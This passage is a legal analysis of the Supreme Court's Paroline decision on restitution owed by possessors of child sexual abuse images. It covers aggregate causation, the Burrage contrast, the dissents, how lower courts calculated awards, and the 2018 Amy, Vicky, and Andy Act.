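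Unlike the secret possessor, Paroline was caught by the police, as was everyone else who owes restitution. Each detected case adds to the total from which a victim learns the scale of the traffic. The parties' agreement ruled out only losses from specific knowledge of Paroline, so he may still have been one of the cases in that total. A possessor may also have passed files on or encouraged others to supply them. Under NESS, a convicted possessor can therefore plausibly be counted as a cause of the distress that follows his detection. The argument is weaker for earlier distress, unless there is evidence that he helped to keep the images circulating. Being one of many possessors is not enough, although the majority and Keren-Paz and Wright all treat it as if it were.

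### Why *Burrage* came out differently

Less than three months before it decided *Paroline*, the Court refused to apply aggregate causation in a drug case. Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died in April 2010 after a binge that included oxycodone, other drugs and heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to his death. Neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it, though one thought his death would have been much less likely if he had not taken it. Burrage faced at least 20 years in prison under a law that applies when death "results from" use of the drug sold.

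The government argued that the heroin only had to contribute to the mixture of drugs, which was itself a but-for cause of death. Scalia rejected this, writing that "results from" means but-for causation in ordinary English and that judges should not stretch a criminal statute against the defendant. He recognised the government's theory as the rule in *Prosser and Keeton*, but noted the treatise's own admission that no judicial opinion had approved the formula by 1984. He also doubted that courts could apply it consistently, since it was unclear whether a drug would have to make death 50 percent more likely, or whether 15 or even five percent would be enough.

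No justice dissented in *Burrage*. Justices Kennedy, Breyer and Kagan joined Scalia's opinion in full and were later in the *Paroline* majority. Because section 2259 defines a victim as someone harmed "as a result of" the offence, *Burrage* seemed to weaken Amy's claim.

In March 2014, Solicitor General Donald Verrilli argued in *Supplemental Brief for the United States* that the but-for test from *Burrage* should not govern restitution. In *Burrage*, causation was part of the definition of an aggravated crime. Prosecutors had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and it brought a fixed minimum sentence that a judge could not reduce to allow for the other drugs the victim had taken. Restitution has a lower standard of proof, and the judge can adjust the amount. The but-for test also had milder consequences in drug cases. Prosecutors could sometimes satisfy it, and a dealer who escaped the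 20-year minimum would still go to prison for selling the drug. The same test would deny restitution to practically every victim whose abuse images a defendant was convicted of possessing.

Verrilli added that even if the formula in *Prosser and Keeton* was new in 1984, courts had already reached the same results. In *Chipman v. Palmer* (1879), a boarding house owner was liable for sewage that mixed with waste from other houses and hotels and created a stench at a rival boarding house downstream. In asbestos cases shortly before Congress passed section 2259, courts let workers recover without proving that they would have stayed healthy but for one manufacturer's product.

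As a fallback, he argued that the Court could hold, as a matter of law, that each possessor is a but-for cause of some additional harm, even if nobody can measure it, because each one at least invades the victim's privacy. This argument is weaker because section 2259 covers financial losses. The invasion is real whether or not Amy learns of it, but one she never hears about doesn't add to her therapy bill. The government itself conceded that nobody could detect such an extra loss, so presuming one in every case would be at least as much of a fiction as anything the majority adopted.

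The U.S. Supreme Court accepted his main argument and held that words such as "result" need not mean but-for causation where the context indicates otherwise. Keren-Paz and Wright consider the causal situations in the two cases similar, and it is difficult to disagree, since both involved a contribution that nobody could prove was necessary or sufficient. So the different outcomes cannot rest on a difference in causation. The Court instead distinguished the cases by the consequences of being a cause, which is reasonable. It decided that a contribution of this kind was too little for 20 years in prison but enough for a payment that a judge could keep small.

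### Contributions that pale beside the others

NESS, at least in the form Wright now defends, can count very small contributions as causes. Suppose D presses on the car with one finger, adding 1 unit of force to the other 150. No pair that includes D is strong enough to move the car, and A and B can move it without him. But under the revised test, the general condition for the car to move is a total force of at least 100 units, and everything that contributed to the force actually present counts. D's push therefore appears to be a cause, though most people would be reluctant to make him pay for the car.

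Section 36 of the Restatement relieves someone of liability if his contribution to a causal set "pales by comparison to the other contributions". The majority cited it against Amy's claim for the full amount. It said Paroline's part was very minor next to that of the uncle who made the images or of distributors who may have caused hundreds or thousands of further viewings. But the opinion next cites a note by the Reporters, the scholars who drafted the Restatement, about a harm produced by two dozen small contributions. They wrote that it is "obviously untenable" to conclude that none of the two dozen was a cause.

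The two statements are compatible if section 36 applies only to a small contributor among large ones. Someone who empties a bucket of dishwater into a river that two factories have poisoned can escape liability, and the owner downstream can still sue the factories. In *Warren*, all the polluters of the creek were small. If each mill could have escaped liability because its share of the total was small, the plaintiff would have had no one to sue.

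Amy's case has both features, because Paroline's role was tiny beside her uncle's and about the same as that of thousands of other possessors. Keren-Paz and Wright would excuse a contributor only if his act alone would have done no more than trivial harm, was not necessary, and was trivial beside the other *individual* contributions, not their total. They think Paroline fails the first condition, since knowing that even one person had viewed the images would cause Amy more than trivial distress. Their last condition helps Amy less than they suggest, because the uncle and the big distributors are individual contributors too, and Paroline's role may be trivial beside theirs. Verrilli argued more simply that Congress settled the matter when it made restitution mandatory for possession. A court could hardly excuse every ordinary possessor as too trivial a contributor under a statute that requires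 possessors to pay.

The majority used the idea behind section 36 of the Restatement as a reason to make Paroline pay less, rather than applying the section as written, which would have released him altogether. In the opinion, the section limits aggregate causation, although the American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2017) lists it among the provisions the Court looked to in adopting aggregate causation.

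### Cause, divisibility and amount

The case raises three separate questions: whether Paroline was a cause of Amy's losses, whether anyone can separate those losses into parts that different people caused, and how much he should pay. Much of the argument among the justices came from treating an answer to one question as an answer to the next.

Roberts and Sotomayor both considered Amy's injury indivisible, meaning that there is no reasonable basis for saying which part each wrongdoer caused. Roberts concluded that Paroline owed nothing, because the government had to prove his particular share and that share was unknowable. But Sotomayor concluded that Paroline owed the full amount, because tort law makes each person who causes an indivisible injury liable for all of it. Roberts also wrote at one point as if restitution covered only harm "caused solely by" the defendant's offence, a standard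 that hardly any loss would meet. Sotomayor gave the example of a gang assault in which no attacker can be tied to a particular injury, and doubted that anyone would deny that victim any restitution.

The majority called it "debatable" whether the harm was indivisible, and the government denied that it was. Verrilli, for the government, pointed out that when several companies' oil fouls a farmer's land, courts estimate each company's share of the damage as best they can. He contrasted this with *Northup v. Eakes* (1918), where the oil caught fire and destroyed a barn, and there was no sensible way to say whose oil had burned which part.

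Keren-Paz and Wright think Amy's trauma is like the barn. At any given moment she has one state of mind, to which all the offenders have contributed, and it cannot be divided into separate shares even in principle. They accept that her distress might in theory be divided over time, since it probably grew for a while as she learned of more viewers. English courts have done something similar for asbestosis, a lung disease that worsens with exposure, by holding each employer liable only for the severity its exposure added. With abuse images, late viewers would then owe little or nothing for doing exactly what early viewers did.

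Finding that a defendant was a cause of an entire indivisible injury does not settle how much he owes. The court in *Warren* held every mill responsible for the ruined creek but still contemplated a separate inquiry into how much damage each had done. Verrilli observed that many courts that accept aggregate causation have rejected joint and several liability. Sebok's *Damages* explains that section 27 of the Restatement deliberately leaves apportionment for later, and that under a newer volume on remedies, those responsible for two simultaneous wrongful causes are liable for "all or part" of the damages. The term "joint and several liability" can add confusion because some courts, as Robertson notes, also use it to mean treating each wrongdoer as a cause of an entire set of injuries that the courts cannot separate.

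Keren-Paz and Wright answer the three questions separately. They argue that Paroline was a real cause of all of Amy's distress after his offence, that the distress was indivisible, and that he should nevertheless not have to pay for all of it. The majority wanted a similar result but reached it through its finding on causation. It thought that liability for $3.4 million would be far too harsh, and for that reason denied that his offence had caused the whole loss. Under its approach, a judge chooses a smaller sum to match his relative role, and that sum then counts in law as the full amount of the losses he caused.

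## The Supreme Court's measure of relative causal role

By the time Amy's claim reached the U.S. Supreme Court, one lower court had awarded her nothing and another had awarded her $3.4 million. Both courts accepted that Paroline had contributed to her suffering, but they disagreed about how much of her loss prosecutors had to connect to him in particular.

### From nothing to $3.4 million

The trial judge wrote in 2009 that everyone involved with images of child sexual abuse, from the abusers who make them to the people who only possess them, contributes to the victim's continuing harm. But the judge required proof that Paroline was a but-for cause of that harm, and prosecutors did not have it.

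Amy could not file an ordinary appeal, because a victim is not a party to a prosecution. She could only ask the Fifth Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes a lower court carry out a clear legal duty. One panel of judges refused in 2009, and another granted the writ in 2011. Soon afterwards, the judges in another possessor's appeal followed the 2011 ruling but doubted that it was correct. That possessor, Michael Wright, had more than 30,000 images of child sexual abuse, including some of Amy, and a trial judge had ordered him to pay her $529,661.

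Fifteen judges reheard both cases together to settle the matter. Judge Garza (2012) wrote for nine of them in *In re Amy Unknown* that each possessor owed Amy the full amount of her losses. Garza relied on section 3664(h), which lets a court hold each of several defendants liable for the whole loss, and saw nothing that limited this power to defendants in the same case. Amy could not collect more than she had lost, because judges across the country could end the remaining orders once she had been paid in full.

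Amy could still collect her losses only once, so a commentary from the Federalist Society was misleading in calling this result a windfall for her. The greater risk was to whoever paid first, because ending the remaining orders spares defendants who have not yet paid without refunding any of the first defendant's payment.

Judge Eugene Davis and three colleagues disagreed with Garza about the amount. They thought every convicted possessor had to pay Amy something, but that trial judges should decide how much, as other appeals courts allowed. The Supreme Court later reached a similar view.

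### How the majority reached a middle figure

According to the Supreme Court's docket for *No. 12-8561*, the justices vacated the Fifth Circuit's judgment on April 23, 2014, and sent the case back to the lower courts. They did not set the amount Paroline owed. Justice Kennedy wrote the opinion, which Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Alito and Kagan joined.

Kennedy began with the proximate-cause requirement, which he applied to every kind of loss, as ten other appeals courts had already done. The Department of Justice had warned in its *Reply Brief for the United States* that without this limit a victim's friend, spouse or individual employer might claim restitution for their own losses. But the limit did little to decide Amy's case. All nine justices accepted that her losses were a foreseeable result of the trade in her images, so if Paroline had caused them at all, he had proximately caused them.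 As Garza had pointed out, a proximate-cause requirement also does not help a judge divide a loss among several people who meet it.

Kennedy's reading of the statute's definition of a victim mattered more. A victim is someone harmed "as a result of" a crime, which he took to mean the crime of conviction, so the judge must focus on what this particular defendant did. Kennedy relied on *Hughey v. United States* (1990), in which a man convicted of one unauthorised use of a credit card did not owe restitution for other uses that prosecutors had charged and then dropped.

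This reading made it hard to hold Paroline liable for all of Amy's losses. Her lawyers compared him to a member of a gang that beats or rapes someone, who must answer for everything the gang did. Kennedy replied that Paroline would be answering for possibly tens of thousands of people, nearly all of whom he had never had contact with. He contrasted this with groups of two, five or even 100 offenders, but did not say how large a group must be before full liability becomes unfair. He also thought an order that large might be an unconstitutionally excessive fine.

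Kennedy also rejected awarding nothing. If the statute required but-for proof, it would be a "dead letter" for people who possess widely traded images. He thought this would defeat both of the statute's purposes, because victims would go uncompensated for a harm that is one of the main reasons the images are illegal, and offenders would think that possession has no victim.

That left an amount somewhere in between. The majority's rule applies when all of the following are true:

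- the defendant possessed images of the victim
- she has outstanding losses from the continuing traffic in those images
- it is impossible to trace a particular amount of the losses to him by a more traditional causal inquiry

The rule is therefore a fallback for cases where prosecutors cannot show but-for causation. They often can show it against someone who produced the images, a parent who allowed their production, a person who sold the child or the first distributor. When the rule applies, the judge must order an amount that "comports with the defendant's relative role in the causal process" behind the victim's general losses. Kennedy used "general losses" to mean everything she loses because of the traffic in her images as a whole. The term excludes losses from the original abuse, which he noted might be difficult to separate. Amy's $3.4 million covered the production of the images as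 well as their distribution and possession, so a judge would have to separate out the losses from the original abuse before working out Paroline's share.

Kennedy wrote that the amount would not be "severe" for someone like Paroline, because thousands of other people had helped to cause the losses. Nor should it be "token or nominal". He suggested that judges start with the victim's general losses and then consider:

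- how many past defendants courts have found to have contributed to those losses
- how many future offenders the authorities are likely to catch and convict
- any reasonably reliable estimate of the total number of offenders, most of whom nobody will ever catch
- whether the defendant reproduced or distributed the images
- whether he had any connection to their original production
- how many images of the victim he possessed
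- any other facts that bear on his relative causal role

The opinion assigns no weights to these factors. Kennedy declined to provide an "algorithm" and called the factors "rough guideposts". He wrote that judges should not turn them into a rigid formula, especially if the formula would produce trivial awards. He added that prosecutors could tell the judge how much restitution other courts had ordered.

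Most of the list came from the Department of Justice, which had drawn on an opinion by Judge Kethledge of the Sixth Circuit. Kethledge wanted judges to compare defendants' culpability, while the Supreme Court told them to compare causal roles. The two comparisons can rank defendants differently. A man whose file-sharing software passes images on without his noticing may do more to spread them than a determined collector who keeps everything to himself, although the collector may be more to blame. The Court also told judges to consider offenders who will never be caught, although the Department of Justice had argued that judges should not reduce a victim's restitution because of people who may never have to pay any.

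Kennedy cited section 3664(h), the provision Garza had used, to show that judges could manage this. It also lets a judge divide restitution according to each defendant's "level of contribution." Kennedy thought assessing one possessor's part in the wider trade required no greater discretion.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A judge who sentences three burglars together can hear evidence about each of them and make sure that their shares add up to the whole loss. The judge sentencing Paroline sees only one of thousands of offenders. Other judges will sentence some of the rest, and nothing ensures that all the awards add up to Amy's losses. But Kennedy used section 3664(h) only as an analogy, which is a more modest use than Garza's. According to the Department of Justice, Amy's lawyers had by then conceded that Garza was wrong to rely on that section and that no statute expressly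 authorised joint and several liability in her case.

### Roberts and the missing amount

Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, agreed that Amy deserved restitution and that Congress had meant her to have it, but he thought the statute Congress wrote made it impossible. Section 2259 borrows the general procedure for proving losses, which works for a fraud or an assault, where the dispute is usually over the value of some property or the cost of a night in hospital. It might even work if one distributor had supplied a handful of possessors. But Amy's images had circulated worldwide for more than a decade, and her injury was indivisible, so nobody could know which part of it Paroline had caused.

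This argument does not depend on the but-for test, because Roberts was willing to assume that aggregate causation made Paroline a cause of Amy's losses. Prosecutors would still have to prove how much of those losses Paroline had caused, and no one had suggested a plausible way to do that.

The government's best suggestion was that judges look at earlier awards. Roberts replied that judges who gave Amy less than her full losses had ordered anything from $50 to $530,000, in cases that were not materially different. He asked whether a judge should use the median or the mean. Either would give the going rate for possessing Amy's images, but the statute requires proof of the harm this defendant caused. The government's lawyer had also admitted that the method "doesn't work very well" in a victim's first case, when there are no earlier awards.

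The $530,000 award, evidently the one against Michael Wright, illustrates Roberts's complaint. The trial judge added $512,681 for Amy's future treatment and counselling to $16,980 for her expert witnesses, but did not explain why Wright should pay for all of her treatment and none of her lost income.

In its brief, the Department of Justice described a more orderly pattern. About 85 percent of Amy's awards, 155 out of 182, were between $1,000 and $50,000, and the average within that range was roughly $5,400. The department expected appeals to reduce the differences over time. Some of the variation arose because the figures covered distributors as well as possessors and included amounts agreed in plea bargains, but the top of the range is still 50 times the bottom.

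Roberts thought the majority's factors would not cure the problem. He wrote that defendants do not receive the due process that the Constitution guarantees if judges set criminal penalties by their own intuitions about who is more at fault. He also doubted that the approach would help Amy much. Most defendants had been paying $5,000 or less, so she would be litigating for years. He preferred to hold that the statute allowed her nothing and "give Congress a chance to fix it".

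Kennedy answered that judges routinely make estimates in sentencing and restitution, and that they could only do their best with the statute they had. This is a good answer to the complaint that the amounts will be imprecise, but it is less effective against Roberts's main point. A judge may estimate the value of a stolen painting incorrectly, but the painting has an actual price. If Amy's injury is indivisible, there is no true figure for Paroline's part of it for a judge to estimate.

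Kennedy accepted for the sake of argument that it was a kind of fiction to say Paroline had caused $1,000 or $10,000 of loss. He thought the Court had to find a causal standard that served the statute's purposes, and that a small fiction served them better than denying Amy restitution. Roberts would respond that choosing the standard was up to Congress.

### Sotomayor and the full amount

Justice Sotomayor, who dissented alone, called the majority's approach sensible but thought Congress had ruled it out. The statute requires payment of "the full amount of the victim's losses" and does not mention a relative or proportional amount. She also pointed out that a judge may not refuse restitution because the victim can be compensated by other sources, which include other offenders. She argued that it would be very strange for Congress to forbid an award of nothing on that ground but allow an award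 of a single penny.

Kennedy and Roberts both read "full amount" as all the losses that *this* defendant caused, and both cited *Hughey* in support. Sotomayor replied that *Hughey* was about losses from other charges and did not address losses that the crime of conviction and other people's crimes produced together. She seems right. *Hughey* prevents a court from making Paroline pay for crimes he was not convicted of, but it doesn't settle whether all of Amy's losses resulted partly from the crime he admitted.

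She also relied on the ordinary tort law that formed the background to the statute. Under the current Restatement, everyone who commits an intentional tort is jointly and severally liable for any indivisible injury it legally causes. Sotomayor regarded possessing images of a child's abuse as an extreme and intentional invasion of privacy. A careless driver might reasonably object to paying the share of another driver who has gone bankrupt. But she thought Congress had decided that people who deliberately viewed these images, rather than the children, should bear the risk that other offenders could not pay.

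The Department of Justice had already argued that intention is not enough, because the rule still covers only an indivisible injury. It reasoned that Amy would have been hurt less badly if Paroline had been the only person ever to see the images, so he had caused only some of her harm. It cited a comment in the second Restatement suggesting that if 100 factories each add a small, unknown amount of pollution to a stream, it may be unjust to make any one of them pay for all the damage.

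The factories closely resemble the offenders in Paroline in their number and the size of their contributions, but a factory usually pollutes as a by-product of making something useful, while Paroline's offence had no useful purpose. Sotomayor's argument is strongest on this point, since the fairness of making someone pay for other people's conduct surely depends partly on his own.

She also argued for full liability on a theory of concerted action, citing an old treatise by Fowler Harper and Fleming James. Under the treatise's rule, people can commit a joint tort without any plan if each knows that the others are doing the same thing and that they will produce a single harm. The majority stressed the lack of contact, and the Department of Justice also objected that the rule had little authority behind it and that the cases generally involved coordination or incitement, as when one person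 wrote a libellous letter and another published it.

Sotomayor accepted that full liability could look unfair to an individual defendant. She proposed to deal with this by adjusting the payment schedule, while still giving Amy an order for the whole sum. A poor defendant would pay what he could afford. One of the orders she cited required the greater of $35 a month or 10 percent of gross income. For a rich defendant, the judge could match the payments to Amy's losses as they arose. Amy's expert had estimated those losses over the next 60 years, and $3.4 million spread over that period is about $56,000 a year. As courts convicted more possessors, their payments would reduce what the rich defendant had to pay in later years.

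This clever solution slows the payments without limiting the debt. If the other offenders have no money, the rich defendant will still pay nearly everything. Amy would also depend on him staying solvent for decades, whereas a major advantage of joint and several liability is that the victim can collect at once from someone who can pay.

### Could one offender recover from the others?

Amy's lawyers answered the fairness objection more directly, saying that a wealthy offender who paid too much could seek contribution from the others. Kennedy conceded that this would ease his concerns somewhat, but he did not think the right existed. Federal law has no general right to contribution, and he found little authority for one between offenders convicted by different courts of separate crimes. The justices could have implied such a right from section 2259, but they rarely do that, and the Department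 of Justice pointed out that Congress had aimed the section at offenders rather than enacting it for their benefit.

Even a legal right to recover money from other offenders might not have helped Paroline much. He would have had to find hundreds of them, sue them, persuade a court to decide what each owed, and collect from people who were often poor or in prison.

Sotomayor agreed that the statute gave offenders no right to contribution but drew a different conclusion. She thought Congress had chosen payment schedules because it did not want courts to spend time on disputes between intentional wrongdoers. Amy's lawyers also noted that the common law traditionally refused contribution to intentional wrongdoers, so on this view an offender who has to pay the full amount has no special grievance. But the government considered it disproportionate for one offender to pay millions while others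 who had done the same thing paid nothing.

The majority's argument against full liability therefore depends partly on a gap in federal procedure. Kennedy wrote that treating Paroline as a cause of everything went too far "especially in the absence of a workable system of contribution". This part of his argument would be much weaker in a civil suit where the defendants can recover from one another, although his objection to holding a defendant responsible for other people's conduct would remain.

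Kennedy also wanted to spread the payments so that as many offenders as possible would learn, by having to pay, that their crimes had hurt a real person. If Amy could collect everything from a few rich possessors, the rest would pay nothing. Kennedy's aim comes from criminal punishment, and it does not necessarily serve the victim, who might well prefer to get her money quickly from a few people. The majority's rule also does not fully achieve that aim. An offender with no money will pay very little under any rule, and one convicted after Amy has recovered all her losses will owe her nothing.

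Amy objected that she would face decades of litigation and might never recover in full. Kennedy replied that Congress had not promised victims "full and swift restitution at all costs". In the Heritage Foundation memorandum *Taking Child Pornography Seriously by Improving Restitution for Victims*, Jipping and Marsh (2025) argue that the majority made restitution more complicated and arbitrary, and they still consider aggregate causation the best standard for crimes like possession. Marsh's view is unsurprising because he represented Amy, but Roberts, arguing from the opposite side, also called the majority's approach arbitrary.

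### Forty-seven dollars

To show what dividing Amy's losses would mean, her lawyers estimated Paroline's "market share" of the harm at one part in 71,000. That share of $3.4 million is a little under $48, and both dissents put it at $47.

The estimate is crude because it gives everyone involved an equal share. If a judge gave Amy's uncle and the distributors larger shares, as Kennedy's reasoning suggests, Paroline's share would probably fall below $47.

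The government said it was not proposing a market-share approach and that no one would need to argue about the size of the market. But Kennedy's list includes both the number of convicted offenders and the number of all offenders, and the result depends greatly on which one a judge uses. The table shows equal shares of Amy's $3.4 million, and its figure of 1,000 is invented.

| People among whom the judge divides the loss | Number | Each person's share |
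|---|---|---|
| Defendants already ordered to pay Amy by December 2013 | 182 | about $18,700 |
| Everyone whom courts eventually convict | 1,000 | $3,400 |
| Everyone in the estimate by Amy's lawyers | 71,000 | about $48 |

Roberts argued that only the last number was relevant, because Paroline's relative role depends on everyone who contributed to Amy's injury, including those the police never find. He was right as a matter of causation, since Paroline's part in her losses does not grow when other possessors are never caught. Roberts therefore doubted that a judge who assessed that part fairly could avoid the trivial awards the majority had forbidden.

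The number of people convicted matters for a different purpose, eventually compensating Amy in full. If courts convicted 1,000 of the 71,000 offenders and each paid $47, she would receive $47,000, less than 2 percent of her losses. To recover everything from the same 1,000 people, she would need $3,400 from each, about 71 times each person's share under the lawyers' estimate. More than $3,300 of each payment would cover the shares of people who were never caught.

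The majority wanted a defendant to answer for his own conduct and "not the conduct of others". It also wanted awards large enough to matter and hoped that Amy would someday recover everything. These aims conflict when most of the wrongdoers are never caught, because a share in proportion to all the offenders is trivial and a larger one would exceed the defendant's part in the harm. The majority told judges to consider both numbers but didn't say which should prevail.

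The government's position was more consistent. It left out people who would never have to pay, treated the convicted offenders as a group that owed Amy everything, and divided the debt among them. She could then recover in full, but only if each convicted offender paid for some who got away. Sotomayor and the government would both have made Paroline bear this risk and differed only in the amount, which was the entire $3.4 million for Sotomayor and a few thousand dollars for the government.

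A payment of $3,400 can be fair even though it exceeds Paroline's causal share, because if he does not pay the excess, Amy must bear that part of the loss herself, and she has done nothing wrong. The majority could have defended its rule this way, but it would have had to admit that the amount depended partly on who ought to bear the loss when other offenders cannot be found, as Sotomayor maintained, and not only on his causal role.

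Judge Southwick, another of the Fifth Circuit's dissenters, had already objected to using predictions about future defendants to set a percentage for the present one. He thought this gave too much weight to defendants' interests. He would resolve any doubt about the amount in the child's favour. Sotomayor also warned that judges would award trivial sums if they focused too much on offenders who are never caught. She suggested that Congress might set fixed minimum payments, so that judges would not have to derive a meaningful sum from a causal share of $47.

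## What courts awarded and what Congress changed in 2018

By the time the Supreme Court ruled, Amy had collected about 40 percent of the $3.4 million she sought. She had roughly 180 restitution orders, but Keren-Paz and Wright report that more than three quarters of the money came from a single offender. By those figures, he paid over $1 million and everyone else together paid less than $350,000, an average of under $2,000 per order. The majority's rule made another payment of over $1 million very unlikely, at least from someone who only possessed her images. Any further recovery would depend on how many offenders judges ordered to pay, and how much.

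### How often victims received an order

*Navigating Paroline's Wake* (Bhatty, 2016) has the most detailed figures. Isra Bhatty had access to confidential court documents as a fellow at the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which collects data on federal sentences. Judges ordered restitution in 13.3 percent of child pornography cases from October 2009 up to the *Paroline* decision, and in 22.2 percent of the 853 cases from the five months after it. Bhatty gives the earlier total as 7,003 in her text, but her table adds up to 8,088, which fits her percentages better.

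| Offence | Cases with an order, before | Cases with an order, after | Median award, before | Median award, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 18.4% of 1,162 | 29.5% of 166 | $3,434 | $6,000 |
| Distribution | 12.9% of 3,619 | 22.2% of 442 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Possession | 12.0% of 3,307 | 17.1% of 245 | $3,000 | $4,000 |

Each award is the total one defendant owed all his victims, so a single victim often received less. The later medians are based on only 145 awards. The highest award against a possessor fell from $1.1 million before the decision to $33,000 after it.

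The earlier percentages come from Bhatty's count of every case, including those in which no victim asked for restitution. Victims who did ask must therefore have succeeded more than 12 or 13 percent of the time, although Keren-Paz and Wright treat those percentages as their success rate.

She also drew a random sample of 100 later cases without an order, to find out why. In 62 of them no victim had requested restitution, and in another 10 nobody had identified a victim. Six involved victims who had already recovered in full, and in 20 the judge had postponed the decision. Only two judges refused because they saw no causal connection between the offence and the losses. By comparison, courts had found no evidence of proximate cause in 23 of 36 earlier cases where a trial judge awarded nothing or an appeals court threw out an award. The two samples are not really comparable, because the earlier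 one consists of written opinions, which judges are more likely to produce when the parties disagree. Even so, the contrast suggests that *Paroline* largely eliminated causation as a reason for awarding nothing.

Bhatty calls the decision "almost entirely inconsequential". That seems too harsh a judgment of its effect on the number of orders, but fairer for the amounts. The decision could do little for victims who never sought restitution, and she thinks many don't seek it because the process is painful. A victim may have to document her losses in hundreds of cases over many years, for a few hundred dollars each time.

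Jipping and Marsh draw the opposite conclusion about frequency from the Sentencing Commission's annual tables. By their count, an average of 87.4 percent of offenders received no restitution order in the five years before *Paroline*, and 91.4 percent received none in the three years after it. The first figure agrees with Bhatty's, but the second would mean that judges ordered restitution in less than 9 percent of cases. Their memorandum also cites a Government Accountability Office figure, which puts the rate at 27 percent for fiscal years 2014 to 2016, and they do not explain the difference. Two of the three counts point to an increase, so their claim that the decision made restitution rarer is doubtful.

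### How judges reached a number

Bhatty found 64 opinions from before *Paroline* in which judges awarded restitution. In 24 of them, the judge chose a sum that seemed reasonable. In 16, the judge divided the victim's request by the number of defendants convicted so far. Eight judges awarded the whole request. Another eight started from the $150,000 minimum in the civil statute, which one California judge divided by 50 defendants to reach $3,000. Six awarded a nominal sum, and two took an average of awards in other cases.

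Judges went on using much the same methods after the decision:

- In Nebraska, a judge halved the victims' losses to estimate the part due to trafficking, then divided by an estimated 10,000 offenders. Five victims received between $18 and $1,910 each.
- In Michigan, a judge began with $1,000 and raised it according to the number of earlier orders and the number and nature of the images, ending with awards of $8,000 to $14,500.
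- In New York, a judge rejected $3,000 as arbitrary, although both sides had agreed to it, and used the median of other courts' awards.
- The federal appeals court in Boston approved $3,150, the price of 18 visits to a therapist.

Courts can find the number of earlier defendants in their records, but dividing a victim's losses by that number means that later defendants owe less as it grows. With losses of $3.4 million, the tenth defendant would owe $340,000 and the 200th only $17,000, even if both had done the same thing. A Kansas judge refused to use the formula in a case where one victim had four earlier awards and another had 502.

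Some judges also tried to allow for future defendants. Jipping and Marsh describe a Rhode Island judge who assumed that the 500 people already convicted over the images of a victim called Vicky might become 1,000, and awarded her a thousandth of her losses. By 2016 the known number was 830, and another judge doubled that. Neither judge had any real evidence for the doubling. The two judges also differed in how they counted the defendant himself. With totals this large, that makes almost no difference to the award, although Jipping and Marsh complain that it was significant. The growth from 500 to 830 convictions cut the share by about 40 percent.

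A 2017 restitution order shows how loosely a judge could use these numbers. Prosecutors had divided Amy's losses, by then $3,367,854, by 215 earlier orders to get $15,664. The judge awarded her $23,000 and treated the many earlier orders as a sign that her request was reasonable. For another victim in the same case, the judge cited the small number of earlier payers as a reason to grant the request in full, so the number of payers did not determine whether an award was high.

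This may have been typical. Bhatty found no formal calculation in 95 percent of the later awards she studied, and most awards per victim were multiples of $500, though the parties had agreed on some of those amounts. She also found no correlation between the size of an award and the number of images the defendant had. But she counted the defendant's whole collection, which weakens the test because the Supreme Court told judges to consider how many images of *the victim* a defendant possessed. A defendant with 50,000 files may have only one image of the victim seeking restitution.

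### Separating the original abuse

Under *Paroline*, a possessor's share should not include losses from the original abuse, but a psychologist's report often gives one figure for everything the victim will need. The appeals courts disagree about how a judge should handle that figure.

The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Galan* (2015) that judges must separate out the losses caused by the original abuse "to the extent possible", but it did not say how large a share those losses should be. In *United States v. Dunn*, also in 2015, the Tenth Circuit reversed an order requiring a distributor to pay $583,955, all of one victim's unpaid losses, partly because the expert's total included harm done by the original abuser.

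The Eighth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Bordman* (2018) and upheld a $3,000 award without any separate calculation. It reasoned that judges already deal with the problem when they consider whether the defendant had any connection to the production of the images. The Fifth Circuit approved similar awards that year. In 2019, the Eleventh Circuit agreed that a judge need not calculate the abuser's part and can instead consider that the defendant only possessed the images.

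The Eighth Circuit's reasoning conflates the size of the total with the size of the defendant's share. Suppose a victim's losses are $1 million, half of them due to the original abuse, and 100 possessors must split the rest equally. Each owes $5,000. If the judge divides the whole million instead, each pays $10,000, half of it for the original abuse, which none of them committed. Considering that the defendant did not produce the images corrects this only if the judge then reduces the defendant's share.

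But the Ninth Circuit's rule requires evidence that may not exist. A psychologist who examined one young victim wrote that the effects of her father's abuse could not be entirely separated from the effects of knowing that strangers watched it. The Nebraska judge's 50 percent was evidently a guess. A judge in Georgia awarded nothing because the psychological reports described only the harm from the original abuse. Amy, unusually, has some evidence, because her therapist thought she had recovered before she learned that people were trading her images.

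### What the 2018 Act requires

In January 2015, Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah introduced a bill to overturn *Paroline*, and the Senate passed it unanimously two weeks later. According to Jipping and Marsh, it would have removed the proximate-cause requirement for most kinds of loss and let an offender seek contribution from others. The Justice Department opposed the change and asked Congress for a separate scheme to pay victims without litigation. In December 2018, President Trump signed the Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act, which included such a scheme and kept the Supreme Court's measure of a defendant's share.

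The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* now requires the judge in a trafficking case to first determine all the losses the victim has suffered, or can reasonably expect to suffer, from anyone's trafficking in her images. The judge then applies the relative-role rule, but must order at least $3,000. Once the victim has received her full losses, no defendant owes her anything more for them. Her full losses are the highest total that any court has found in a final order, so a low estimate in one case does not cap her total recovery.

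The wording appears to help defendants who want losses from the original abuse excluded, because the total covers losses from trafficking, which the Act defines separately from production. But one of the Act's findings quotes a professional society's view that the abuse, the recording and its later distribution "become psychologically intertwined". The courts have not settled which matters more. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America versus Caleb Robert Wien* (2026) concerned a possessor who owed three victims $25,000 in all. The judges quoted the new wording but followed their 2019 decision, which interpreted the old statute. Wien had conceded that the precedent was against him, and the judges did not consider in their opinion whether the Act had changed anything.

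In a finding that has attracted more attention, Congress wrote that victims should receive compensation for the harm from "every perpetrator who contributes to their anguish", and that "such an aggregate causation standard" reflects how these crimes hurt people. Yet the operative text makes each offender pay only a share. This looks like a contradiction to Jipping and Marsh, who use "aggregate causation" to mean that each defendant is jointly and severally liable for all of the harm. The conflict is smaller if the term only concerns whether a possessor is a cause, because the Act can then still limit what he pays. Jipping and Marsh accept that findings generally have no legal force of their own, so the operative text would prevail anyway.

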